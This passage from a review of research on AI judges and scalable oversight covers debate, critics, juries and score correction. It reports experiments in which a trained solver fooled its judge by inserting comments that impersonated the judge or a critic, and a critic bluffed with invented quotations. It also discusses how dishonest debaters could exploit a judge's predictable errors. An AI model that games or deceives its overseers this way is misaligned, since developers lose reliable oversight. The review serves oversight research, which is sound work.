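| Consultant wrong (230 sessions) | 39% | 63% |

Judges moved towards the consultant's answer about as much when it was wrong as when it was right. The consultant made people much more accepting (the signal detection criterion c moved from about 0 to −0.7) but hardly any better at telling true claims from false ones (sensitivity, d′, rose only from about 0.6 to 0.7). When the consultant argued for the wrong answer, just over half of the judges who had started with the right one changed their minds.

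### The case for debate

Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei proposed debate in 2018 as a way for people to supervise systems that know more than they do. Their central claim is that lying convincingly is harder than refuting a lie.

Suppose an AI presents a 200-step proof with a mistake in step 137. A judge who cannot check the whole proof might accept it. If a second AI points to step 137, the judge needs to check only that step. The first AI may defend the step, and the second can then narrow the dispute to a single line of algebra. If both AIs expect this, the first has less reason to present a false proof.

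Irving and colleagues showed that, under ideal conditions, this narrowing would let a judge with limited time settle questions far too complex to check directly. They left open whether people could follow real debates well enough. Later work has tried to make it easier for the honest side to win. *How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (2026) gives a protocol in which an honest critic can defeat a false claim with overwhelming probability, whatever the other side does. An earlier protocol guaranteed only that a winning strategy existed, which could depend in complicated ways on the opponent's strategy. But the critic wins by identifying a flawed sub-claim for the human judge, and a judge who accepts claims too readily could still fail to reject it.

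Debate has another advantage for a judge whose main problem is leniency. Suppose the judge from the first section, which accepts 90% of true claims and 70% of false ones, hears one true answer and one false answer to the same question and has to choose between them. Leniency makes both answers more acceptable, so it no longer favours the false one. If the judge chooses whichever looks more credible, signal detection theory predicts that

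share of right choices = Φ(d′/√2)

where Φ gives the share of a normal curve below a given point. With this judge's d′ of 0.76, the share is about 70%. Even with a neutral threshold, the same judge would be right only about 65% of the time on single claims.

This calculation assumes that the judge favours neither speaker and that debating doesn't make the false answer look any better. Both assumptions can fail.

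### The experiments of 2024

In *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (2024), Akbir Khan and colleagues tested debate with questions about science-fiction stories that the AI experts could read but the judge could not.

Debate led to more accurate verdicts than consultancy, and human judges did better than language models. Recchia and colleagues also report that judges agreed more often with stronger consultants, including when the consultants argued for the wrong answer, so a more capable consultant made the judges less accurate.

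Some of debate's benefit came from hiding the story from the judge. An honest debater could quote passages the judge had not seen, and earlier work had found that debate helped less when judges could read the text themselves. The result is therefore less relevant to a code reviewer, who already has the whole program and needs help finding the fault in it.

Zachary Kenton and colleagues, also in 2024, tested weaker language models as judges on a wider range of tasks. When the judge could see everything the debaters saw, debate did not consistently beat asking the judge to answer the question directly. Compared with open consultancy, debate made judges more accurate when the AI under supervision had chosen the wrong answer but less accurate when it had chosen the right one, a trade-off similar to the one produced by warning judges about lies.

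In Recchia and colleagues' first experiment, half of the participants read arguments for both answers before talking to the model. They moved less towards the model's answer than the others did, and were more accurate when it was wrong, with no clear loss when it was right. Their overall accuracy was 73%, against 69% for the others, but the researchers' main test showed no reliable difference in how much the two groups improved.

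### When a critic helps a model judge

*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) examined why debate helps some model judges and not others, using 976 programming problems and 120 visual logic puzzles from ARC-AGI-2. The judge could see the full problem and proposed solution, but not the hidden tests or answers that showed whether the solution was right.

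A strong model, the proposer, wrote a solution and argued for it. In open consultancy, the proposer argued alone. In debate, a critic using the same model also argued for or against the solution, depending on whether it agreed. In both setups, a weaker model then judged whether the solution was correct.

The researchers scored judges with macro-F1, which gives equal weight to how well a judge identifies correct and incorrect solutions. If 60% of solutions are correct, a judge that accepts everything has 60% accuracy but a macro-F1 of 37.5%. The table shows how much debate improved this score over open consultancy and, based on a review of judges' written responses, how often they did their own checking when they reached a correct verdict.

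| Debater and judge | Task | Gain from debate, in points | Judge checked, consultancy | Judge checked, debate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-122B and Qwen3.5-35B | Code | 14.0 | 99% | 98% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro and Gemini 3 Flash | Puzzles | 14.0 | 88% | 91% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.5 | Puzzles | 15.7 | 100% | 100% |
| gpt-oss-120B and gpt-oss-20B | Code | 1.4 | 82% | 31% |
| Qwen3.5-35B and Qwen3-4B | Code | −0.2 | 67% | 53% |

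Debate helped in the first three pairings and made no reliable difference in the last two. The gain depended partly on the judge's prompt. With simpler instructions, the first pairing gained 7.3 points instead of 14.0, because the judge did better under consultancy.

In the three successful pairings, debate reduced the share of wrong solutions accepted by judges by 7.3 to 10.0 percentage points, while the share of correct solutions they rejected stayed roughly the same. A stricter threshold alone would have made judges reject more correct solutions too, so the critic must have helped them tell right solutions from wrong ones. It could do this by giving them something specific to test, such as an input that made the program fail.

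One-sided defence made judges more likely to agree with the proposer in general, as Rahman and colleagues' figures show it does in people. On the puzzles, the proposer's explanations helped judges recognise correct solutions but also led them to accept more wrong ones. On the programming problems, adding a second independent consultant did not close the gap with debate, so the critic's benefit did not come only from extra computation.

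When Claude Opus 4.5 saw only a proposed solution, it had the opposite problem and rejected too many correct ones. Debate mostly led it to accept more of these, although it also got better at identifying wrong solutions. A critic that is free to agree can therefore correct an overly strict judge as well as a lenient one.

### Checking an objection or summarising it

Elasky and colleagues argue that a critic helps only if it is better than the judge at telling right solutions from wrong ones and the judge treats the critic's objection as a claim to check.

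Suppose a critic objects that a program fails on an empty list. One judge traces the program on that input and finds that it crashes. Another writes that the proposer considers the program correct and the critic disagrees, then decides which of them sounds more convincing. Because the second judge treats the objection as testimony, its verdict is the same as if it could not have tested the objection.

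In the two unsuccessful pairings, judges did much less checking of their own once a critic took part. For gpt-oss-20B, the share of correct verdicts that involved such checking fell from 82% to 31%, and to 16% when the judge saw only the critic's opening statement. The critic seems to have replaced some of the judge's own checking.

But the critics in these pairings were also no better than the judges at classifying solutions, so even a judge that checked every objection would have gained little. These results therefore can't show which condition mattered more. The successful pairings also used the most capable models, and five pairings are too few to separate these two conditions from general ability. A clearer test would give the same judge a strong critic in some trials and a weak one in others, and separately vary whether the judge had to test each objection.

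In the successful pairings, the judges scored within three points of their critics, which is close to what they would have scored by simply copying them. The transcripts suggest that these judges did check. Critics mostly erred by approving wrong solutions, so a judge that relied on them would let those errors through.

Rebuttals rarely changed the verdict. Judges who saw only the opening statements reached the same verdict as those who saw the full debate in 94% to 99% of cases, so one independent critique provided nearly all the benefit of debate.

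### People and models judging the same kind of dispute

People have benefited from debate in two more recent experiments. In Rahman and colleagues' study, two GPT-4o debaters with access to reference sources argued for opposite verdicts on a COVID-19 claim. Judges' accuracy rose from 63.2% to 70.1%. Judges with mainstream views switched from a right answer to a wrong one in 8.6% of debates, compared with 22.9% of consultancy sessions. Debate's advantage over consultancy was smaller for judges with sceptical views and could have been due to chance.

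In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) tested people and models on little-known scientific and technological developments. They chose human judges so that about half began with a correct general belief about the topic and half with a false one. Claude Opus 4.5 played the debaters and the consultant. The table shows judges' accuracy before and after each kind of session. The model judges in the table received no instructions about what to believe.

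| Study | Judge | Setting | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rahman and colleagues | People | Consultancy | 61.4% | 60.0% |
| Rahman and colleagues | People | Debate | 63.2% | 70.1% |
| Carro and colleagues | People | Consultancy | 51.3% | 48.8% |
| Carro and colleagues | People | Debate | 41.3% | 57.6% |
| Carro and colleagues | GPT-5.2 | Debate | 84.9% | 90.4% |
| Carro and colleagues | Claude Sonnet 4 | Consultancy | 84.4% | 76.6% |
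| Carro and colleagues | Claude Sonnet 4 | Debate | 85.3% | 79.0% |
| Carro and colleagues | Gemma-3-4B | Debate | 72.3% | 47.5% |

The rise from 41.3% to 57.6% was statistically significant, but guessing could explain part of it. There were two possible answers, so a debate that merely confused these judges into guessing would have raised their accuracy to 50%, a gain of almost nine points. The percentages imply about 92 judges, too few to show that 57.6% is reliably better than guessing. Rahman and colleagues' judges started above 50% and still improved, which is stronger evidence that debate helps people recognise the truth.

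Of the model judges without assigned beliefs, only GPT-5.2 improved significantly. All three small open models became less accurate, though only Gemma's drop was statistically significant. The larger models probably knew most of the answers already, so debate couldn't help them much, but that doesn't explain the drops in accuracy.

Carro and colleagues also instructed some models to hold a particular belief about the topic. With one consultant, Claude Sonnet 4's accuracy fell from 92% to 75% when it was assigned the correct belief and rose from 11% to 21% when it was assigned the false one, as one would expect if it sometimes accepted whatever the consultant argued. With two debaters, it moved slightly towards its assigned belief, with accuracy rising from 91% to 93% for the correct belief and falling from 13% to 8% for the false one.

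This result may be partly because the judge was following instructions. It was told to answer from the assigned perspective but also to change its mind if the debate gave good reasons, and a model could reasonably prioritize the first instruction. Other models responded differently. When Gemini 2.5 Pro held the false belief, debate raised its accuracy from 4% to 20%.

Groups of judges showed the same contrast between people and models. When the researchers combined people's verdicts, giving confident judges more weight, debate raised the groups' accuracy from 45.8% to 65.3%. Comparable votes among copies of Claude Sonnet 4 produced no significant gain. When three copies discussed a debate after watching it, a copy that disagreed with the other two changed its answer 25% of the time, compared with 8% for copies in the majority. Discussion in such a panel can increase confidence in a shared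 mistake.

Models are not always worse than people at judging debates. In Rahman and colleagues' study, model judges reached 69.8% accuracy with debate by default and 78.5% when they adopted the personas of particular people, compared with 70.1% for the human judges.

### Letting the speakers resolve their disagreement

In *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight*, Jiang, Chen and colleagues (2026) tried to spare weak judges from choosing between two experts. Two strong models that disagreed about a question looked for the central point of dispute, examined the evidence and could change their answers. A weaker judge then read the discussion and gave a verdict. In the debate version, each model had to keep defending its original answer.

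The questions came from three expert-level exams, and the judges were GPT-4o-mini and Gemma-3-4B. In every case, exactly one of the two experts had started with the right answer, so picking between them at random would have scored 50%. Judges averaged 62.1% with disagreement resolution and 49.2% with debate, so on average debate did not help them tell which expert was right. On the hardest exam, GPT-4o-mini was right in only about a third of debates. It did better on that exam when it read arguments that each expert had written independently.

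Disagreement resolution raised accuracy by making the judge's own judgment almost irrelevant. The experts reached agreement in at least 96% of cases, and the judge, GPT-4o-mini, then adopted their shared answer in 605 of 607 cases, including those where it was wrong. Jiang and colleagues call agreement on a wrong answer an "agreement trap", which arises when the expert that was right gives in to the one that was wrong. As an expert, GPT-4o changed its answer especially often, from wrong to right in 50% of its recorded decisions and from right to wrong in 36%.

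Always accepting the initial answer of the stronger expert in each pair would have been simpler and scored 64.6%, slightly better on average than disagreement resolution. Disagreement resolution did better than this rule for one pair of experts and worse for the other.

Jiang and colleagues also assume that the experts try to find the truth, and say that both their method and debate are vulnerable when a model is fundamentally dishonest. A judge that accepts every agreed answer would give no protection if two systems made the same mistake or cooperated to mislead it. With stronger judges, the advantage disappeared and debate did slightly better than disagreement resolution.

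### What happens when models train to win debates

The experiments so far used models that had not been trained to persuade these particular judges. A judge's mistakes matter more during training, because rewarding wrong answers teaches the model to produce more of them.

Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026), in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, trained a Gemini model to solve mathematics problems, using the approval of a weaker Gemini model, the judge, as the reward. The judge did not change during training. The researchers knew the right answers but used them only to measure the results.

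Without a critic, the solver learned to fool the judge. Its rewards kept rising while its accuracy fell, and the judge's verdicts became less closely related to whether answers were right. The solver began to insert comments that impersonated the judge or a critic, and about 90% of its solutions contained them by 30% of the way through training. The judge's responses shrank from about 3,000 words to 500 and became more superficial.

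In debate training, a critic received a higher reward when the judge rejected the solution. The judge's verdicts stayed informative for much longer than without a critic, and the solver kept most of its gains as training went on. The solver's best accuracy was 74.7%, compared with 72.6% without a critic and 77.3% when the researchers rewarded right answers directly. That improvement is modest, but avoiding the later decline matters more, because developers who don't have the right answers can't tell when to stop training.

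However, the critic also learned to exploit the judge. In early trials without a word limit, its critiques grew much longer, and it soon won on almost every problem, whether or not the solution was right, so the judge that had accepted too many solutions now rejected too many. Limits of up to 150 words prevented this but left the critic less room to explain a subtle error. Kenton and colleagues think that debate training will probably lead the players to hack the judge unless developers restrict them.

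The critic was rewarded only when a solution was rejected, so it learned to attack solutions in general, even when a prompt told it to be honest, confirm correct solutions and raise only serious flaws. In Elasky and colleagues' experiments, by contrast, the critic had not been trained for such a reward and could agree with the proposer.

Kenton and colleagues then weakened the judge by turning off its step-by-step reasoning and limiting its replies to fewer than 50 words. The critic relied mainly on bluffs, such as invented quotations from the solution or false claims that the solver had misread the problem, and these easily swayed the judge. Letting the solver reply made the judge's verdicts more reliable, and the solver became nearly as accurate as when it was trained with the normal judge and a single critique.

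This helps explain why rebuttals made no difference in Elasky and colleagues' experiments. If a critic raises mostly real faults and the judge checks them, a rebuttal adds little. Rebuttals are more useful when the critic has learned to bluff and the judge is too weak to notice.

The experiment used mathematics, where a false objection is relatively easy to expose. Kenton and colleagues expect judges to find it harder to tell plausible arguments from sound ones in subjective areas. They also found that a critic learned only slowly to persuade the judge of the truth, even when rewarded for it, although the same model could learn to tell right solutions from wrong ones accurately. They suggest that the judge may have been too hard to persuade or its verdicts too noisy.

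### Whom does a trusting judge believe?

A judge's truth bias doesn't predict whom it will believe in a debate, because a judge that tends to believe everyone still has to decide what to do when speakers contradict each other. The experiments suggest that judges differ in how they do this.

Claude Opus 4.5 tested the objection and usually benefited. The weakened Gemini judge often sided with the critic, even when the critic was bluffing. Claude Sonnet 4, when assigned a belief, tended to side with the speaker who supported it. GPT-4o-mini did much better when the speakers had already agreed, because it could adopt their answer without choosing. Of these habits, only testing the objection gives a true argument an advantage over an equally confident false one.

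The effect of debate also depends on whether the judge has already seen the evidence. A judge with modest reasoning skills can still improve when a debater reveals a passage it has not seen. If the judge already has all the evidence, debate helps only when a debater points out something the judge missed and can verify. This fits Khan's positive results with stories hidden from the judge and the weaker results from Kenton's 2024 experiments. It may also explain why human judges have gained more from debate than model judges, since the humans usually knew little about the topic and the models often knew the answer.

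Carro and colleagues tentatively suggest that debate works best when the gap in ability between debaters and judge is moderate. A judge as capable as the debaters learns little from them, while a much weaker one cannot evaluate their arguments. Their results with human judges don't fit this neatly, because the gap was probably largest for humans, who still improved.

A judge's predictable errors are especially dangerous if debaters can learn them. Carro and colleagues report that a 2026 theoretical analysis by Konstantinos Voudouris and colleagues showed that systematic errors by a judge could let dishonest debaters win. Debaters can't reliably exploit random mistakes, but if a judge always trusts an objection that quotes a line number, a critic can learn to quote one every time. In a debate that narrows to smaller and smaller claims, a dishonest debater could also steer the dispute towards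 the kind of claim the judge is known to get wrong. The judge's average accuracy would then be a poor guide to its safety, because the debaters would be choosing which of its weaknesses to test.

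## Which corrections reduce over-acceptance, and what do they cost?

Telling a judge to be stricter reduces how much bad work it accepts, but usually makes it reject more sound work too. Giving the judge something specific to check, such as a suspected error, can help it catch more bad work without raising more false alarms, though this takes more computation. A developer who only wants to know how good a system is overall can leave the judge unchanged and correct the score with a formula.

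### Making the judge stricter

A developer can shift a judge's threshold for acceptance by changing its prompt. Warnings and stated base rates made models less likely to judge human writers truthful, but did not make the models more accurate on average. When given balanced examples, the small judge that Ahmad and colleagues tested accepted about as many answers as people did.

*How Much Do LLM-as-a-Judge Design Choices Matter?* (Vaugrante and Hagendorff, 2026) found the same trade-off in ten recent models. The models checked 600 answers to very hard exam questions against the correct answers. With a minimal prompt, 81.3% of their errors were false acceptances. With a long prompt that added grading rules, examples and a step-by-step procedure, the share was 52.4%. Accuracy hardly changed and averaged 96.5%, or about 21 errors in 600 verdicts. The longer prompt therefore reduced false acceptances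 from roughly 17 to 11 but increased false rejections from roughly 4 to 10. Most of the correct labels came from near-unanimous agreement among the judges, so the test would miss errors that almost all of them shared.

The effect of such instructions varies by model. In *SLMJury*, telling the small model Phi-4-mini to be strict lowered its accuracy by almost 12 percentage points in one setting, because it began to reverse its own correct verdicts. The six personas tested had little effect on the study's best judges.

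How the prompt states the base rate may also matter. *CogBias* (2026) cites research in which GPT-4 neglected base rates about as much as people do, and other research in which models neglected them less when the problem gave counts instead of percentages. "10 of every 1,000 actions are harmful" may therefore work better in a monitor's prompt than "1% of actions are harmful", though a developer would need to test this.

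These prompts mostly move the threshold and do little for discrimination, so they exchange one error for the other, as suspicion does in people.

A numerical cut-off gives the developer more control than a prompt. The judge scores each item, people grade a sample, and the developer sets the cut-off so that the judge rejects, say, at most 5% of the sound items in the sample. This requires finely graded scores, because no cut-off can separate two items with the same score. *LLM-as-a-Verifier* (2026) points out that ordinary judges often give complex solutions the same score, because they report only the most likely score and discard the probabilities of the others.

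### What a stricter judge does to training

False rejections can do more damage than you would expect from their number if they cluster in one kind of item. Yue and Vance (2026), in *Blind Spots Travel, Knowledge Stays Home*, trained small models to answer short factual questions or say "I don't know". An answer earned 1 point if the judge accepted it and 0 if not, while "I don't know" earned half a point.

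At its default threshold, a Qwen judge accepted 70% to 80% of the untrained models' answers, many of them wrong. A Llama model trained with this judge gave 18 wrong answers per 100 new questions, compared with 11 for one trained with an answer key. The researchers then raised the threshold until the judge accepted only 35% of answers, those it rated more than 98% likely to be correct. At this threshold, it rejected the correct answer "Rome" for the capital of the Roman Republic because it rated that answer only 96% likely to be correct.

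The training questions included 12 about capitals of former states that the Llama model answered correctly, and the strict judge rejected 11 of those answers. After training, the model answered "I don't know" for 98% of the 187 other former-state capitals it could name before training. When the researchers blocked the words "I don't know", it gave the right capital for 94% of those it had refused, so it had retained most of the answers. It still answered almost all questions about present-day capitals.

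With a milder threshold, at which the judges accepted as many answers as the answer key did, two of the four judges still made the Llama model refuse to give about 40% of the former-state capitals it knew, compared with only 4% to 5% under equally frequent random rejections. Neither the model's overall accuracy nor its rate of "I don't know" answers revealed the problem.

A model can sometimes work around false rejections. In an experiment in *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse* (2026), a verifier rejected every answer in English. A Qwen model learned to answer in Chinese and then improved, so the errors only delayed its training. But if a verifier rejects every answer in one subject, the model has nothing to learn from in that subject.

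For short factual questions, Yue and Vance replaced the judge by rewarding each model for giving the answer that most of its samples had given before training. This worked about as well on new questions as training with the answer key. When asked for capitals of former states that it knew, the Llama model refused only 11% of the time.

### Juries and vetoes

Taking a majority vote among several judges can make leniency worse. Suppose three judges each accept 96% of valid items and reject 25% of invalid ones, and their errors are independent. The majority would accept about 99.5% of valid items but reject only about 16% of invalid ones.

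| Rule | Valid items accepted | Invalid items rejected |
|---|---|---|
| One judge decides | 96% | 25% |
| Majority of three decides | 99.5% | 16% |
| Any one of three can reject | 88% | 58% |

Each judge usually accepts an invalid item, so a majority of the three usually does too. Letting any single judge veto an item catches more invalid ones, but it also means that one judge's mistake is enough to reject a valid item.

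Jain and colleagues tried both rules with their 14 judges of feedback on student programs. Majority voting rejected 19.2% of invalid comments. A minority veto, which rejected any comment that at least four judges called invalid, caught 30.9% and still accepted 95.5% of valid comments. For each of six models, they also used the share of comments accepted under each rule to estimate how often the model's feedback was valid. After they repaired many of the missing verdicts, the largest error in these estimates was 4.8 percentage points with majority voting and 2.8 with the veto. They chose the four-vote threshold by checking it against human labels, so a developer would need labelled data to set the threshold for another task.

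In 1,000 comments, 75 of them invalid, this veto would catch about 23 invalid comments and reject about 42 valid ones. Its d′ is about 1.2, compared with 1.1 for a typical single judge in the study, so 14 judges together were hardly better than one at telling valid comments from invalid ones.

The judges made the same mistakes. If 14 judges each accepted 96% of valid comments and rejected 25% of invalid ones, and their errors were independent, rejecting every comment that at least four judges voted against would remove about 48% of invalid comments and only 0.2% of valid ones.

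Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, measured this overlap in nine models from seven families. The models decided whether one sentence followed from another, contradicted it or did neither, and Kohli compared their verdicts with the majority view of 100 people. If k judges' errors have an average correlation of r, the number of independent judges they are worth is

k / (1 + (k − 1)r)

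The correlation between the nine judges was 0.39, so they were equivalent to about 2.2 independent ones. Adding more judges with the same correlation could never raise this number above about 2.6. All nine were wrong on 51 of 1,000 items. If their errors had been independent, this would have happened on fewer than one. The panel was right 72.0% of the time and its best member 71.8%. Finding the best member requires labelled data, so a panel can still protect a developer who doesn't know which judge to trust.

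Using different models or prompts does not remove the errors that judges share. In *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026), ten judges were equivalent to about 3.5 independent ones, and shared errors remained across model families, prompt styles and training seeds. Asking the same model repeatedly helps even less. In *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (Yang, Hou and Yang, 2026), five votes from a small Qwen model raised its accuracy only from 46.3% to 48.2%. Yue and Vance's strict judges also shared their doubts about former states, so a majority vote of five judges removed 85% to 95% of the former-state category from the trained models' answers.

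### Letting an unsure judge pass the case on

Street recommends that people abstain when they lack good evidence, and a model judge can do the same. In *JEV-as-a-Judge* (2026), an inexpensive judge decides the cases it is confident about and sends the rest to a stronger one. The inexpensive judge's confidence predicted its errors with an AUROC of 0.76, and 0.84 on a set of paired answers matched for style. On prose without a reference answer, every language model judge in the study performed close to chance but was still confident.

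*Judge, Retrieve, or Abstain* (2026) adds a guarantee that, with high probability, the judge's error rate on the cases it decides stays below a chosen limit. The developer uses human-labelled examples to find how much uncertainty to tolerate. If the judge is too uncertain, it searches the web, and if it is still too uncertain, it passes the case to a person.

A limit on total errors may not prevent over-acceptance. If 7.5% of items are invalid, a judge that accepts everything meets a 10% limit. A developer worried about false acceptances should instead limit the share of invalid items that the judge accepts.

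Confident mistakes also get past this kind of filter, and a second judge might not catch them. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) collected 84 of the most confident errors made by Jev, a model that outputs probabilities instead of text. Language model judges gave the same wrong answer in 96% of their verdicts on these items, compared with the 50% expected if their errors were unrelated to Jev's.

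Developers should also check whether a judge's stated confidence matches its accuracy. Lukassen and colleagues tested eight judges of Jev's type on pairs of answers. The worst calibrated, Solar Decide, had an average confidence of 90% but was right only 67% of the time. The better calibrated judges were no less biased. Irrelevant cues mostly changed low-confidence verdicts, but rewriting the better answer in an emotional tone also changed high-confidence ones.

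### Giving the judge something to check

A judge discriminates better when it has more useful evidence. An independent critic can provide this evidence by pointing to a possible fault, as in the successful debates in Elasky and colleagues' study. Khullar and colleagues showed that a model also judges its own action better when it reviews the action in a new conversation, which requires one extra request.

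For code, the judge can run a test. *What Makes Good Data for Training Coding Agents?* (2026) used models from two families to look for wrong patches that had passed a task's official tests. For each patch they flagged, the models had to give a counterexample, an input on which the patch failed. The researchers then turned the counterexamples into new tests. To avoid rejecting good work, they kept a new test only if the reference solution and every patch not labelled wrong passed it. This left 493 tests for 143 tasks.

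Running a counterexample shows what a program does, but it doesn't always show whether the task forbids that behavior. Two of the researchers, who did not know the models' verdicts, each reviewed 15 patches that the models had labelled wrong. One judged 10 of them to be wrong, and the other judged 12 to be wrong.

Nie, Ye and colleagues (2026), in *One-Sided Verification Under Limited Expert Review*, applied a similar idea to mathematical proofs, where a judge often has no test to run. In their method, OSVerify, a model looks for possible errors in the whole proof, then in smaller and smaller parts. A validator receives the full proof with one suspected error at a time and decides whether the error is real and serious enough to invalidate the proof. OSVerify rejects the proof if the validator confirms any such error.

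Just telling a judge to look harder for errors tends to produce more false objections, which the validator is meant to remove. On research-level proofs, the same model's AUROC rose from 0.68 when it judged whole proofs to 0.90 when it judged individual suspected errors.

The table shows the share of invalid proofs that each method rejected while rejecting no more than 5% of valid ones. All methods used gpt-oss-120b, an open OpenAI model.

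| Method | Putnam competition | Hard2Verify | Research-level proofs |
|---|---|---|---|
| One verdict | 0% | 54.4% | 0% |
| 16 verdicts with a cut-off | 38.4% | 69.2% | 35.9% |
| OSVerify | 70.4% | 84.7% | 58.0% |
| OSVerify with trained validator | 89.6% | 83.2% | 62.3% |

The zeros mean that a single verdict rejected too many valid proofs to meet the 5% limit. Sampling 16 verdicts made it possible to set a cut-off, but adding more soon stopped helping. OSVerify caught more invalid proofs at the same limit, so it was better at telling valid proofs from invalid ones.

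If only one proof in 20 is valid and the Putnam figures hold, an expert would have to read about 13 proofs to find each valid one with the 16 verdicts, seven with OSVerify and three with the trained validator. Nie and colleagues chose the cut-offs using the same proofs they tested on, so the results in real use would probably be somewhat worse.

OSVerify's main drawback is the computation it requires, since it searches up to seven parts of each proof and checks every suspected error 16 times. On the research-level proofs, it still did better than repeated verdicts when both methods used the same amount of text. With stronger models, it also found errors in all 11 OpenAI mathematics preprints it checked. Experts confirmed the errors, though the papers' main conclusions still held after the errors were corrected.

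### Accepting only after passed checks

Another approach is to reject a claim unless it passes enough checks. Zhang, Foster and Sedoc worked out when this gives a person good grounds to accept a model's claim (*Human–LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof*, 2026). The person chooses what to check and the model supplies the details. Each passed check adds evidence, but a persuasive explanation does not. The person accepts the claim when the evidence reaches a threshold set in advance, and rejects it if any check fails or time runs out.

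Suppose each check exposes a false claim at least half the time, whatever the model says, and a true claim passes each check 98% of the time. A true claim might fail a check because the model answers badly or the person makes a mistake. A person who accepts only claims that pass five checks will accept at most about 3% of false claims and about 90% of true ones. With ten checks, those rates fall to 0.1% and 82%. More checks reduce over-acceptance but cause more false rejections, even if every check is good.

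The guarantee depends on knowing how likely a check is to expose a false claim. If a model says that a conference schedule has no conflicts, the organiser can check randomly chosen requirements against the records. But if only one of 200 requirements is violated, a single random check has a 1 in 200 chance of finding it. For many claims, such as whether a research report omits something important, nobody knows how likely a check is to expose an error. Zhang and colleagues' simulations also used a second language model instead of a person. The answers this model accepted without asking for changes were more accurate than the rest for only some pairs of models.

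### Training judges on difficult errors

Training can help verifiers distinguish correct answers from incorrect ones if it includes mistakes that are hard to spot. *Diagnosing Sampled LLM Reasoning in Formal Geometry* (2026) used verifiers to help choose among several candidate answers to geometry problems. On the hard problems, taking the most common answer scored 42.9%. A 7-billion-parameter verifier raised this to 46.2% when trained only on easy and medium problems, and to 53.4% when also trained on hard ones. An untrained verifier more than four times as large reached 47.3%, and calibrating its scores added about half a point.

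Nie and colleagues trained their validator on both serious errors and false or minor objections, so it learned to confirm good objections and dismiss bad ones. Training improved its performance a lot on the Putnam problems and less on the research-level proofs. Performance fell slightly on Hard2Verify, where the untrained validator already did well.

Trained judges also have weaknesses. Gupta and Joshi report that specialised verifiers are more accurate than general models but fail to recognise correct answers written in an unexpected form. Even after training, verifiers that write out their verdicts could also be fooled in up to 77.9% of cases by simple patterns in an answer, whereas verifiers that output only a score remained robust. A developer who plans to train another model against a judge should therefore test the judge on such patterns as well as on ordinary mistakes.

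### Correcting the reported score

Judges still make errors after better prompts and further training, as *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) notes. If a developer knows how often they err, a formula can correct the overall score. A judge accepts some items because they are valid and others by mistake, so

accepted share = true share × true positive rate + (1 − true share) × (1 − true negative rate)

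Solving for the true share gives

true share = (accepted share + true negative rate − 1) / (true positive rate + true negative rate − 1)

Suppose a judge accepts 96% of valid answers and rejects 25% of invalid ones. If it accepts 87.6% of a system's answers, the true share of valid answers is (0.876 + 0.25 − 1) / (0.96 + 0.25 − 1), or 60%. If the judge actually rejects 35% of invalid answers, the true share is 73%.

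| Judge accepts | True share if it rejects 25% of invalid answers | True share if it rejects 35% |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | 24% | 48% |
| 87.6% | 60% | 73% |
| 94% | 90% | 94% |

When the system is poor, more of the accepted answers are mistakes, so the estimate is more sensitive to the judge's rates. A result below 0% or above 100% suggests the assumed rates are wrong or the sample is too small.

*How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* explains how to estimate the two rates from answers that people have graded, and how to calculate the uncertainty. By its formula, if people grade 100 valid and 100 invalid answers to measure the rates in the example, the 60% estimate has a margin of error of about 20 percentage points, however many answers the judge then scores. Grading 200 randomly chosen answers by hand, without the judge, would give a margin of about 7 points. A judge whose rates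 are both 90% would be worth using, because the margin falls to about 5 points. In the paper's comparison, none of seven judges beat human grading alone on Chatbot Arena, where people choose between two models' answers, but GPT-4.1-mini did on an easier test.

The formula works even if the new system is much better or worse than the one people graded, as long as the judge's two rates stay the same. A simpler correction, which subtracts the judge's average overestimate on the graded answers, fails in that case. Suppose 92.5% of the graded answers were valid. The judge in the example would accept 94.4% of all the graded answers, an overestimate of 1.9 points. Subtracting this from the new system's acceptance rate of 87.6% gives 85.7%, but only 60% of its answers are valid.

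Jain and colleagues extended the formula to many judges and systems at once. From the share of each of 14 models' comments that each of the 14 judges accepted, their regression method estimated the true shares and the judges' rates that best explained these numbers. Human labels for some of the models anchored the estimates. Without human labels, the largest error was 15.8 points. With labels for five models, the error on the sixth averaged 1.2 points across the six possible choices of which model to leave out.

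That result is less impressive than it sounds, because the true shares all lay between 86.5% and 95.4%. Using the average of the other five models as the guess for the sixth would have been off by about 2.3 points on average. The method also assumes that a judge's rates stay the same for every system it reviews, but judges can miss a far larger share of a strong model's errors than of a weak one's. A developer who used a rate measured on a weak model to score a strong one could greatly overestimate the strong model's accuracy.

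Correcting the score doesn't change which bad answers the judge accepts, so it is useful for comparing systems but not for guarding against harmful actions.

### How to test a corrected judge

A test should use items like those the judge will see in practice, with labels from people or from checks that don't rely on the judge. It should include natural mistakes from current systems, because planted errors may be easier to find. If a model will review its own work, the test also needs actions the model has just taken, in the same conversation format, because stored examples can hide self-attribution bias.

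The developer should then report the share of valid items accepted and the share of invalid items rejected, each with its margin of error. With 200 invalid items, the margin is up to 7 percentage points either way. Reporting both rates for each kind of task would also reveal a loss like the one Yue and Vance found with former states.

Evaluators should count missing or unreadable verdicts separately. In one experiment by Yang, Hou and Yang, the software recorded any unreadable first verdict as a vote for the first answer. If a monitor's software treats unreadable replies as "accept", the monitor will look lenient for reasons unrelated to its judgment.

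The next step is to convert the rates into numbers of errors at a realistic base rate. Suppose a correction lowers a judge's true positive rate from 96% to 84% and raises its true negative rate from 25% to 54%. If 75 of 1,000 items are invalid, the corrected judge rejects about 22 more invalid items but also 111 more valid ones. The correction is worthwhile only if accepting an invalid item is more than about five times as harmful as rejecting a valid one.

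Developers can miss overcorrection if they test only on bad work, because a judge that rejects everything gets a perfect score. Li and colleagues' jury became far too strict after a single change of instructions. Testing the judge on only sound work, including some that looks unusual, would expose this lie bias. Developers should repeat both tests whenever the judge, its prompt or the system under review changes, since any of these changes can alter the error rates.
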